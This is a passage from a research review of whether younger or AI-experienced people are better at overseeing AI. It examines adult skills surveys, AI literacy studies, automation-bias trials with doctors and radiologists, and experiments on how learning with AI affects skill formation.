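The first test measured reasoning and computer skill together, and people who could not or would not work on a laptop received no problem-solving score. About a quarter of respondents in the first cycle took the survey on paper. The OECD designed the 2023 test to also cover problems outside digital settings, so it would not confuse problem solving with computer skill. Respondents took it on a tablet, after a tutorial on tapping and dragging.

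Comparing the 40 per cent of Nordic adults at the higher levels of the old scale with the 5 per cent at the top of the new one does not show whether skills improved or declined, because the two tests measured different skills. A hypothetical 60-year-old who plans complicated building work but has never used a mouse would have had no score in the first cycle and might have had a high one in 2023. A hypothetical 20-year-old who handles email quickly but sticks to a plan after it has stopped working might have done well on the first test and poorly on the second.

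However, the age gap appears on both tests. Younger adults still led after the OECD tried to exclude computer skill from the measurement, which suggests that they have more than surface fluency with computers. The OECD may not have excluded computer skill completely, since people in England without everyday computer experience were more likely to score low in all three subjects. Younger adults have also had more education. The share of 25-to-34-year-olds with a degree or similar qualification rose from 27 to 48 per cent between 2000 and 2021.

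### Separating age from year of birth

Literacy and numeracy scores are comparable over time because the OECD asked many of the same questions in both cycles. The results for England show how to tell an age effect from a cohort effect. Patel's *OECD finds ‘significant improvements’ in young adults English and maths* gives the scores for 16-to-24-year-olds, and Wheater and Classick's *A decade later* (2025) gives those for the older group.

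| Group in England | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 in 2012 | 265 | 256 |
| Aged 16–24 in 2023 | 279 | 276 |
| Aged 25–34 in 2023 | 285 | 280 |

The first two rows compare people of the same age who were born eleven years apart. The later-born group scored about 14 points higher in literacy and 19 in numeracy, which looks like a cohort effect. The first and last rows show roughly the same generation as it grew older. Its scores rose by 19 points in literacy and 24 in numeracy, so people in England also improved during their twenties, which is an age effect.

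Something that raised everybody's score in 2023 is unlikely to explain either gain between 2012 and 2023, because older people's scores did not rise. Literacy among 45-to-54-year-olds fell from 271 to 262, and numeracy did not change significantly in any group over 35.

The groups do not match exactly. People aged 16 to 24 in 2012 were about 27 to 35 in 2023, and the later group includes adults who moved to England after 2012 and never attended school there. The OECD also tested different people each time, and only 38 per cent of those approached in England in the second cycle took part.

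In England, 16-to-24-year-olds had no such lead in 2012. They scored almost exactly the same as people aged 55 to 65, who averaged 265 in literacy and 257 in numeracy. By 2023 the younger group was about 20 points ahead in both. Whether England's results seem to show that growing up with computers improves these skills therefore depends on which year is used.

Computers are an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because young people in other countries grew up with them too. In the countries that took part in both cycles alongside England, literacy among 16-to-19-year-olds went from 275 to 272, not a significant change. Among all participants, literacy improved for 16-to-24-year-olds only in England, Finland and Norway, according to the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*. England's government did change schooling, raising the age for leaving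 education or training to 18 and requiring students who had not passed English and mathematics at 16 to keep studying them. Classick, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 (PIAAC)*, found that young adults in England, and their parents, had more education than in 2012, and linked this to such reforms.

In the Slovak Republic, young adults' literacy and numeracy fell on both comparisons. Its 16-to-24-year-olds had lower literacy in 2023 than people of that age had in the first cycle. People aged 27 to 34 in 2023 also had lower literacy than their own generation had at 16 to 23, whereas England's young adults gained skill over the same years. By 2023, Slovaks aged 35 to 44 had the highest literacy in the country. Lithuania and Poland also declined on both comparisons, although the OECD advises caution about Poland because many respondents answered in unusual patterns.

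Literacy among 16-to-24-year-olds fell in eight countries. The fall in New Zealand was large but is doubtful, because Earle, Satherley and Marshall (2024) warn that a low response rate may have made the 2023 sample unrepresentative. In the United States, the share of 16-to-24-year-olds at the lowest literacy levels rose from 16 per cent in 2017 to 25 per cent in 2023, according to Ed Post's *Many Young Adults Are Barely Literate, Yet Earned a High School Diploma*. So cohort effects exist, but they are positive in some countries and negative in others, even though these countries use much the same technology.

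Age effects also matter for planning, because many senior overseers will be in their fifties. In nearly half of the countries, the older generations lost more than 20 points in literacy between the two cycles. People aged 55 to 65 in 2023 had lost about 40 points since the first cycle in Korea and Poland but only 11 in the Flemish Region of Belgium, and their scores did not change significantly in Denmark, Germany or Sweden. Today's 30-year-olds may likewise lose some of their lead over today's 60-year-olds as they age.

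Whether young adults keep their skills may depend on their work. In the first cycle, Korean workers in their late twenties were among the best in the OECD, but in the second cycle that age group was only average. The Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, blames a pay system that rewards years of service more than skill. Asia Business Daily's *Cognitive Skills of Korean Workers Decline from Early Adulthood* reports the institute's estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in numeracy raises pay by 3 per cent in Korea and 8 per cent in the United States. The institute did not test whether changing the pay system would preserve people's skills, but its account suggests that employers who want competent overseers at 50 need to give them a reason to maintain their skills.

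### Education, experience and breadth of use

In *Digital natives: where is the evidence?*, an analysis Eynon later summarised, Helsper and Eynon (2010) used a British survey to examine how far age explains the way people use the internet. Education, experience, gender and breadth of internet use all helped to explain who behaved like a digital native, and some of them mattered more than generation. An adult could therefore become much like a digital native by using the internet for many purposes. The data were self-reported, so they are better evidence about use and confidence than about judgement.

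Test scores fit this conclusion. In England, adults with a degree or similar qualification scored 53 points higher in adaptive problem solving than adults who had not finished upper secondary school, while the gap between people aged 25 to 34 and those aged 55 to 65 was 27 points. In literacy, people aged 25 to 34 across the OECD outscored those aged 45 to 54 by 15 points, while the most educated outscored the least educated by 76, according to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information processing skills among adults*. Qualifications are an uncertain guide to skill, however. Finns who had only finished upper secondary school read better than graduates did in 19 of the 31 countries and economies.

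People who already have strong skills are more likely to go to university, which explains part of the education gap. Even so, an organisation that knew a candidate's education and experience would learn little more about their skills from their age.

### Spotting false news and phishing

Detecting deception online is closer to an overseer's task than reading or arithmetic is, and study results differ on which age group does it better. In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) linked Americans' survey answers to what they had shared on Facebook during the 2016 election campaign. People over 65 shared far more articles from false-news sites than the youngest users did, even after the researchers adjusted for political views.

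But people can share an article without believing it. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan et al., 2024) pooled experiments in which Americans judged whether headlines were true or false. Older participants were better at telling them apart. They were also more inclined to call any headline false, but the analysis measured that tendency separately, so general suspicion does not explain their advantage. Perhaps older people judge headlines well when asked to but share carelessly without that prompt. An overseer who had the skill to judge an AI's work but did not use it would fail in much the same way.

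Results on phishing, in which fraudsters send messages that imitate a trusted sender, conflict as well. In *Who falls for phish?*, Sheng and colleagues (2010) had people play an office worker dealing with email, and those aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to be deceived. They attributed this partly to less education, fewer years online and less aversion to risk, all of which may change with age. In *Susceptibility to spear-phishing emails*, Lin and colleagues (2019) sent simulated phishing messages to young and older volunteers who did not know which messages were fake. Older women were the most likely to click, and only the younger volunteers became more careful over the weeks of the study.

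Differences in method may explain part of the conflict, since a role-play has no real inbox or consequences. Each study also tested people at only one period in their lives, so the effects of age cannot be separated from those of birth year. The studies do not show that either younger or older adults are generally better at detecting deception.

### The supply of experts

Most adults will never oversee an AI system. A country whose adults are only averagely skilled could still find enough excellent auditors, because it needs few of them, and even 5 per cent of ten million adults is half a million people. The supply of experts depends on how many adults are highly skilled, which can change differently from the average skill level.

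A modest difference in average scores can mean a large difference in the share of top performers. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 47 points, averages of 262 for the younger group and 233 for the older group would put about 9 per cent of the younger group and 2 per cent of the older group above 326, where Level 4 begins. The younger group's share would be nearly four times as large, although its average is only about 12 per cent higher. In England, 9 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 and 2 per cent of people aged 55 to 65 actually reached Level 4. This is probably the survey's most encouraging result for anyone who expects younger generations to supply better overseers.

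Falling averages among schoolchildren do not prove that there will be fewer highly skilled adults, because the share of top performers can grow without any change at the bottom. Between the two cycles, the share of adults at the two highest numeracy levels rose in 11 countries and economies where the share at the lowest levels did not change. In literacy, the top group grew in Denmark, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Flemish Region, but shrank in Korea, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland and the Slovak Republic.

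A high score in general problem solving does not make someone an expert. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics scored only 10 points higher on the adaptive test than other graduates, although they have much technical knowledge that the others lack. The survey does not measure specialist skills such as reading a head CT or finding a fault in a program.

### Did home computers produce more experts?

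British home computers of the early 1980s, such as the BBC Micro and the ZX Spectrum, started up ready for the user to type a program. Even a child who only wanted to play a game had to type a command to load it. Magazines printed whole games for readers to copy line by line, and one typing mistake could stop the program from working until the reader found it.

In the mid-2000s, Eben Upton and colleagues at the University of Cambridge noticed that fewer people were applying to study computer science and that applicants knew less about it. Many applicants in the 1990s had taught themselves to program at home, whereas a typical later applicant had done a little web design. Their concern about this led to the Raspberry Pi, a cheap, bare computer for young people to experiment with. The later applicants, born in the late 1980s, belonged to the generation of supposed digital natives, while most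 of the earlier ones were born before it.

Schools did not make up for what children no longer learned at home. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reported in *Shut down or restart?* (2012) that many pupils learned little beyond basic skills such as using a word processor. It partly blamed a shortage of specialist teachers, and called for schools to teach computer science as a separate subject.

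In *File not found*, a 2021 article in The Verge, Monica Chin described university lecturers whose students did not understand what it meant for a file to be in a particular folder. The students were used to searching for what they wanted, which works well except when they have to tell a program exactly where its data are.

These cases suggest how easy-to-use technology can produce surface fluency. People often learn how a machine works when it breaks, by guessing the cause, trying a fix and seeing whether it helps. Software that saves documents automatically, installs itself and hides its folders gives users fewer faults to fix and fewer chances to learn. Curious users can still find out how it works, but they can use it without knowing. An AI chat window hides even more, because it accepts ordinary sentences and usually replies in fluent prose even when the answer is wrong.

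The evidence for this explanation is thin. The Cambridge account is based on the impressions of staff at one selective university, and strong programmers may have begun choosing other courses or jobs. The lecturers in Chin's article did not test earlier students for comparison. Folders are also a simplification that hides how a disk stores data, so a student who has never used them has missed one layer of the machine, which may not be the most important one.

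There can be more experts even when the typical user knows less. Suppose that one million children have home computers and 5 per cent learn to program well, producing 50,000 programmers. If ten million children later have computers and only 1 per cent learn, there are 100,000. Free tutorials and cheap hardware may also have helped curious children learn more than their predecessors could. To find out whether home computing produced more experts, researchers would need to know how many children used computers and what share of them learned how the machines worked. They can't get either number from the recollections of lecturers and admissions staff.

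## Are the people who use AI most better at judging its answers?

Most AI answers never reach an appointed overseer. The person who asked the question decides whether to rely on the answer, so users are by far the largest group of informal overseers. Some people already use AI every day and others hardly at all, so comparing them also gives an early look at what AI natives might be like. If people learn to judge AI answers by using AI, heavy users should already be better at telling good answers from bad ones.

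### Self-ratings and tests of AI literacy

Researchers can measure AI literacy by asking people to rate their own knowledge or by giving them a test with right and wrong answers. The Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy (SNAIL) uses 31 self-rated items on technical understanding of AI, critical appraisal of it and ability to apply it. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) wrote a test of 25 multiple-choice questions on where organisations use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. In some of their studies they used a second test, whose 17 questions came from Claude and ChatGPT.

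The two methods can give different results for the same person, because a self-rating also measures confidence. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may feel expert because it is easy to use and usually works. Similarly, most of the eighth-graders in ICILS felt able to judge websites. Tully and colleagues objected that existing scales mostly measure whether people believe they have the necessary skills.

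Tests of knowledge about AI are also an imperfect measure of how well people can oversee it, because a person may know what training data are and still miss a contract clause that an AI made up. To measure that ability directly, researchers have to give people wrong answers and see who notices, and fewer studies do that.

### People who know more about AI are less keen to use it

Most people assume that those who know more about AI want to use it more. When Tully and colleagues asked 301 people online, 64 per cent predicted this. All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with high AI literacy.

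In one study, however, students who scored higher on the test planned to rely on a chatbot less. The 234 American undergraduates, members of Generation Z with an average age of 19, had a median score of 18 on the 25-question test. They then said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it at all to submitting its text as written. Students with ten more correct answers placed themselves about half a point lower on that scale.

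A second study asked 401 online workers, whose average age was 44, how often they had used various AI tools in the past six months. Those who scored lower on the 17-question test reported more use, even after accounting for their general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology. The pattern therefore appeared among both teenagers and middle-aged adults. But the two groups took different tests, so their scores do not show which generation knows more, and neither study tested whether one age group trusts AI more than another.

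The relationship is also weak. The published statistics imply that test scores account for about 5 per cent of the variation in the students' willingness to use AI and about 8 per cent in the workers' reported use, so plenty of heavy users are knowledgeable. The student data are also noisy. 42 per cent of the students failed an attention check, although excluding them did not change the result.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem are more likely to be awed by it, and awe makes them want to use it. People with higher scores thought AI more capable, so those with lower scores were not simply overrating it. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, people who knew more were instead more willing to use AI. Knowledge of AI may therefore make people more selective about using it,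 which is some evidence in favour of AI literacy, but not evidence that using AI is enough.

None of this shows that using AI makes people ignorant. The people who know least may be the most eager to start using it, and may then learn something from it. But even if they did, they still knew less than people who used it less.

### Do users know which of their answers are right?

Users who cannot follow how an AI system works could still have a good sense of when to doubt it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 246 people in the United States. Each person solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT open beside the questions, and had to message it at least once per problem.

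They got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no help averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the average user did slightly worse than someone who accepted every answer would have. Fifty-nine per cent of users described pasting in the questions and trusting what came back.

Knowing roughly how many answers are wrong is of limited use to an overseer who doesn't know which ones. After each problem, the participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their average confidence was 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. If you took one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person would have been more confident in the right one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

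The headline finding by Fernandes and colleagues was that people with higher AI literacy judged their own results less accurately. However, participants rated their own literacy, using the SNAIL scale, after they had finished the problems. Only the technical part of the scale correlated with overestimation, and the correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. People who rate themselves generously would tend to claim both more technical knowledge and more correct answers, which could produce such a correlation even if knowing about AI did not impair their judgement.

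The finding that self-rated AI literacy did not help seems more secure. People who rated their literacy highly were more confident, but they did not solve more problems and were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Whether AI makes calibration worse is less clear. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group and promised everyone a small payment for estimating their score accurately. The 245 people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and the 207 without it by 3.9. AI had raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount.

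Later experiments had conflicting results. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, compared how well participants predicted their scores on a final test. People who had worked with AI and people who had not did not differ significantly, and both groups predicted slightly too low. AI also did not significantly change how well their confidence tracked whether each answer was right. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, by contrast, participants made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of help with memory and judgement, and confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no help. The tasks and the kinds of help differed, which may explain the conflict. Working with AI did not clearly improve calibration in any of these experiments, but they were short, and habits built up over years could be different.

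### A trial with doctors trained in AI

The law school problems tested ordinary users. Doctors trained in AI should be harder to mislead, since they know their subject and have been warned about the tool. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

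Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three other doctors, who did not know which advice each participant had seen, scored the diagnostic reasoning.

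Doctors who saw only sound AI advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who saw some flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. Both groups saw sound advice in three of the six cases. If the whole difference came from the other three, flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on average in those cases.

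Automation bias doesn't account for all of that loss, though, because the comparison group had correct advice on those cases rather than no advice. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the help the other group got. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the loss came from being misled and how much from lacking correct advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced automation bias, but the results make it hard to believe that the course eliminated it.

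A follow-up trial gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendation, so even trained doctors evidently benefited from being told when to be suspicious.

### Experience with AI and experience in the subject

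The Pakistani doctors were trained in AI, but experience in the subject may matter more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had made. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

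| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A supervisor could hardly have told the beginners from the experts while the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got over half of those images wrong. The experiment used an invented product with a high error rate, so its figures can't be used to predict what would happen in a hospital.

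Results from a more realistic setting are much more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without a specialised AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with its help. Only 12 of those 120 readings, a tenth, met the study's definition of harm from adopting the model's error. The pathologists were working in their own field and could examine the same tissue as the model, whereas a person who reads a chatbot's summary without opening the document has no source to check it against.

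### Where experience or training did help

Rejecting good advice is also a calibration failure, and the evidence for AI training is better here. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors scored 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to the model gained almost nothing from strong advice.

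A later trial had a very different result. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that among 58 doctors, those using GPT-4o scored 71 per cent and those using conventional resources scored 43 per cent. The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, says that all of them had AI training first. Because both groups had the training, the trial measured the effect of having the AI, not the effect of the training. The training may have taught the doctors to get more out of the model, but the two trials also differed in their doctors and cases.

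*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* comes closer to testing a course. Family doctors and internists from several countries scored higher on clinical cases when they used AI after a tailored course than they had before it. The study had no comparison group, and its participants were volunteers who completed both tests, so the effect of the course can't be separated from the effects of the AI, motivation and practice.

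People who are more willing to accept good advice can also accept more bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. The doctors also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When a doctor had been wrong and the model was right, the chance that the doctor would switch answers rose from 34 to 77 per cent if they judged that the sources supported the model's answer. When a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the same judgement lowered the chance that the doctor would keep the right answer from 92 to 35 per cent.

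Careful users are supposed to look up the source, and these doctors had formed a view of the sources before they were misled. Checking is therefore not enough. Users also need to know the subject well enough to judge whether a source that seems to support the answer really settles the question.

### How people check AI in everyday use

Trials also show how people behave over an hour or two while researchers are watching. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent, while the share who said they could check whether solutions to difficult problems were correct rose from 86 to 91 per cent and then fell to 68 per cent.

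Hümmer and colleagues' data are too limited to establish the growing gap they see between what people delegate to AI and what they can verify. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people dropped out between waves while others joined. Students made up 43 per cent of the first wave and 61 per cent of the last. The fall to 68 per cent could come from a few newcomers.

The study also asked people only whether they thought they could find errors, and never tested whether they could. Their falling confidence might mean that their skill was fading, or that they had become better calibrated after six months of seeing AI mistakes. On the hardest problem in the last wave, 94 per cent of those who rated ChatGPT's solution believed it was correct, while 48 per cent of participants submitted a correct answer. The gap isn't a reliable measure of overconfidence, because the first figure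 covers only people who rated a ChatGPT solution and the second includes people who worked without it.

For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. They most often decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result, rather than on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. They gave AI web-page layouts, routine database operations and automated tests, but handled business rules and overall system design themselves. One said she used AI only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't judge the result.

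This is a sensible rule, and the interviewees seem to have adopted it early in their careers, which contradicts the common view that novices accept whatever AI produces. One developer, whose employer provided structured training, said that people trust the tool less as they learn more about how it works, and learning about AI had at least made her more cautious.

The rule only works for people who know what they are able to check and stick to it under pressure. One developer let AI write a business rule for a financial project when he hadn't mastered the rule himself. The client found the mistake, and the team had to reverse the operations. Nearly all the interviewees said that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them. Some of them may have been right, but the pattern is a reason for caution about their accounts of their own checking, because Bastos and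 Ribeiro did not compare those accounts with the interviewees' code.

### Which parts of oversight competence come from using AI

People clearly learn to operate AI by using it regularly. The German participants settled into routines that combined their own thinking, web searches and ChatGPT, and the Brazilian developers knew which tasks it usually handles well. The developers' knowledge goes beyond surface fluency because it includes a rough sense of where the system fails. But people can learn this from use only if they find out about the AI's mistakes. Otherwise, they mostly come to see it as reliable.

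People do not seem to get better at judging AI's answers just by using it more. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI were no better at picking out their wrong answers, and doctors with 20 hours of training still did worse when the AI's advice was faulty. Training may help people benefit from good advice, but it may not help them resist bad advice, because trusting AI more can make them more likely to follow both.

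Knowledge of the subject gave the clearest protection, and people get it by doing the work rather than by using AI. The experienced radiologists had learned to read mammograms before they saw any AI ratings. People who start out with AI may have to learn the subject differently, or may not learn it as well.

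## Does learning with AI build or weaken the skill needed to check it?

Many people now entering law, medicine or programming have AI available as they learn. Whether they will know their subject well enough to check AI's work depends on how AI changes the practice they get as they learn.

A trainee programmer usually learns by attempting a task, getting something wrong and finding out why. She then recognises the same fault sooner, both in her own programs and when she checks someone else's. If an AI assistant writes the program for her, she has no mistakes of her own to learn from. If it fixes her mistake at once, she may never understand what went wrong. But it can also explain the error message and leave her to fix the program.

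### Replacing practice and supporting it

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, describes this difference with a simple model. If z is a person's skill without AI, e is the effort she puts into practice and a is her use of AI, then

z = L(e, a), where L(0, a) = 0.

L stands for the process of learning. The condition on the right means that a person who uses AI without effort gains no skill, however much she uses it. Yao also assumes that effort always adds to skill, and that it adds more when people use more AI. Suppose two trainees each hand in ten working programs a week, one after working through them with hints and the other after pasting in finished code. Their employer sees the same output from both, and only a task without AI would reveal the difference in skill.

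These assumptions may not hold. Yao acknowledges that people can learn by reviewing and criticising work they have delegated, so they may still learn something when delegation replaces practice. A hint that comes too early might also make effort less productive. The model is useful mainly because it explains how the same tool could make some people more skilled and leave others with little skill.

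Trainees can also lose practice when someone else controls the machine. Yao cites Matthew Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which the expert controlled the procedure from the console and needed less help, so trainees took part less. The usual way of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to learn.

### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) directly tested whether learning with AI affects the skills people need to check its work. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance developers who wrote Python code at least once a week. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once.

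The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request.

Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered the library's main concepts, reading code, and finding and diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. They left out questions on writing code because they expected exact syntax to matter less as AI writes more of the code.

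Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that developers who worked with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67 per cent. The underlying paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen developer who worked without AI would outscore one who worked with it about seven times in ten.

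The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone in that group completed the second task, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time. The AI group therefore knew less about the material even though they had got through slightly more of it.

The gap was largest on the questions about debugging and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors, typically three each compared with one in the AI group. Some were typing mistakes that taught little. Others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation without telling the program to wait for it. Fixing that mistake requires learning how Trio schedules tasks, which the quiz tested.

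This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Shen and Tamkin did not plan in advance to compare types of question, and they varied access to AI, not the number of errors.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
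| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find errors or confirm the code was right | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent on the quiz, roughly the same as developers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. Those who relied on the AI for debugging took the longest and scored lowest, so spending more time on a task doesn't guarantee learning. People who retyped the AI's code scored no better than people who pasted it.

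Each of these groups is tiny, and the participants chose how to work. Developers who ask why code works may be more curious or more able to begin with. Because access to the assistant was assigned at random, the experiment shows that access lowered scores on average, but it doesn't show that the people who delegated everything would have scored 69 per cent if told to ask for explanations.

### Objections to the coding study

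The developers took the quiz right after working for at most 35 minutes, and Anthropic cautions that it may not predict longer-term skill. Those who had used AI might catch up after a month with the library, while the others might forget what they had learned. Participants were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. Developers who must maintain the code have more reason to understand it, though deadlines at work can also discourage learning.

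In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand over all of it, but questions what this implies. He points out that GPT-4o was already an old model and that a better one might have caused its users fewer problems. But if people learn from errors, fewer problems could mean they learn even less. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which require less work from the user, but they did not test any.

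Goedecke also argues that faster work may make up for learning less from each task. A programmer who learns 75 per cent as much per task would learn as much overall by doing a third more tasks. In the experiment, the four people who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the group without AI, so they could have done about a fifth more tasks in the same time. But their quiz scores were lower, and if those scores are a fair measure of learning, they would have needed to do about 70 per cent more tasks to learn as much as the group without AI.

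With today's faster agents, the extra volume could be much larger. But people may learn different things from delegating many tasks than from struggling with a few. Goedecke expects them to gain breadth at the expense of depth. For example, an engineer might know what every part of a large system is for but be unable to diagnose a fault in any of them.

### Taking the help away

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) provides firmer evidence on different ways of using AI, because they varied the tool. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, they gave some high-school mathematics students a standard ChatGPT interface during practice and others a tutor that offered hints instead of full solutions. Yao reports that the standard interface raised practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered grades in later exams taken without AI by 17 per cent. The tutor also raised practice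 grades, without lowering exam grades.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about that tutor, saying it only partly mitigated the harm. They ran three randomised trials of their own with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In each trial, one group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other without it. The sidebar was then removed, and everyone answered the same three questions unaided, with the option to skip any of them.

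| Trial | People analysed | Correct after AI help | Correct after no help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped after no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not solve at least three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by asking the AI for the answers. In the second trial, they tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers was 6 points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

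After the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27 per cent had asked for hints or clarification. Those who asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, although the two groups had done about equally well beforehand. As in the coding study, people chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the whole difference.

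Giving up matters for oversight because an overseer often has to keep looking after the first few checks find nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people give up, but did not test either. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels more tiring. People who never struggle alone may also not find out what they can do, which would make them worse at judging their own abilities.

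Frustration could also explain some of the skipping. Participants lost the AI without warning partway through the work, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. In the second trial the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so they lost less. The trials lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they don't show whether the effect would last even a day. Barcaui (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, did find a lasting loss among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

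Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, looked more closely at what people do while help is available. They had 124 American graduates put six objects in order according to five rules. Participants solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right. Each request revealed the position of one object and lowered the participant's score by a fraction of a point.

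Wu and colleagues encouraged different amounts of AI use by making help cheaper for some participants than for others. From the first stage to the last, the number of objects correctly placed per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. These differences are only weak evidence of harm, because the difference between the group without AI and the group with cheap help would pass only a lenient statistical test. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but the group with cheap help was slower.

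Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent reasoning before their first request for help on each puzzle predicted their progress better than how often they asked. One more minute of such reasoning out of 20 went with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers later. The number of requests did not predict progress once they accounted for initial ability. People chose when to ask, so this too is only an association, but it suggests that trying first matters more than using AI rarely.

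Wu and colleagues also found that people's results with AI help made them look more skilled than they were without it. An employer who picks overseers based on their AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate their skill.

### Chess, Go and tutors

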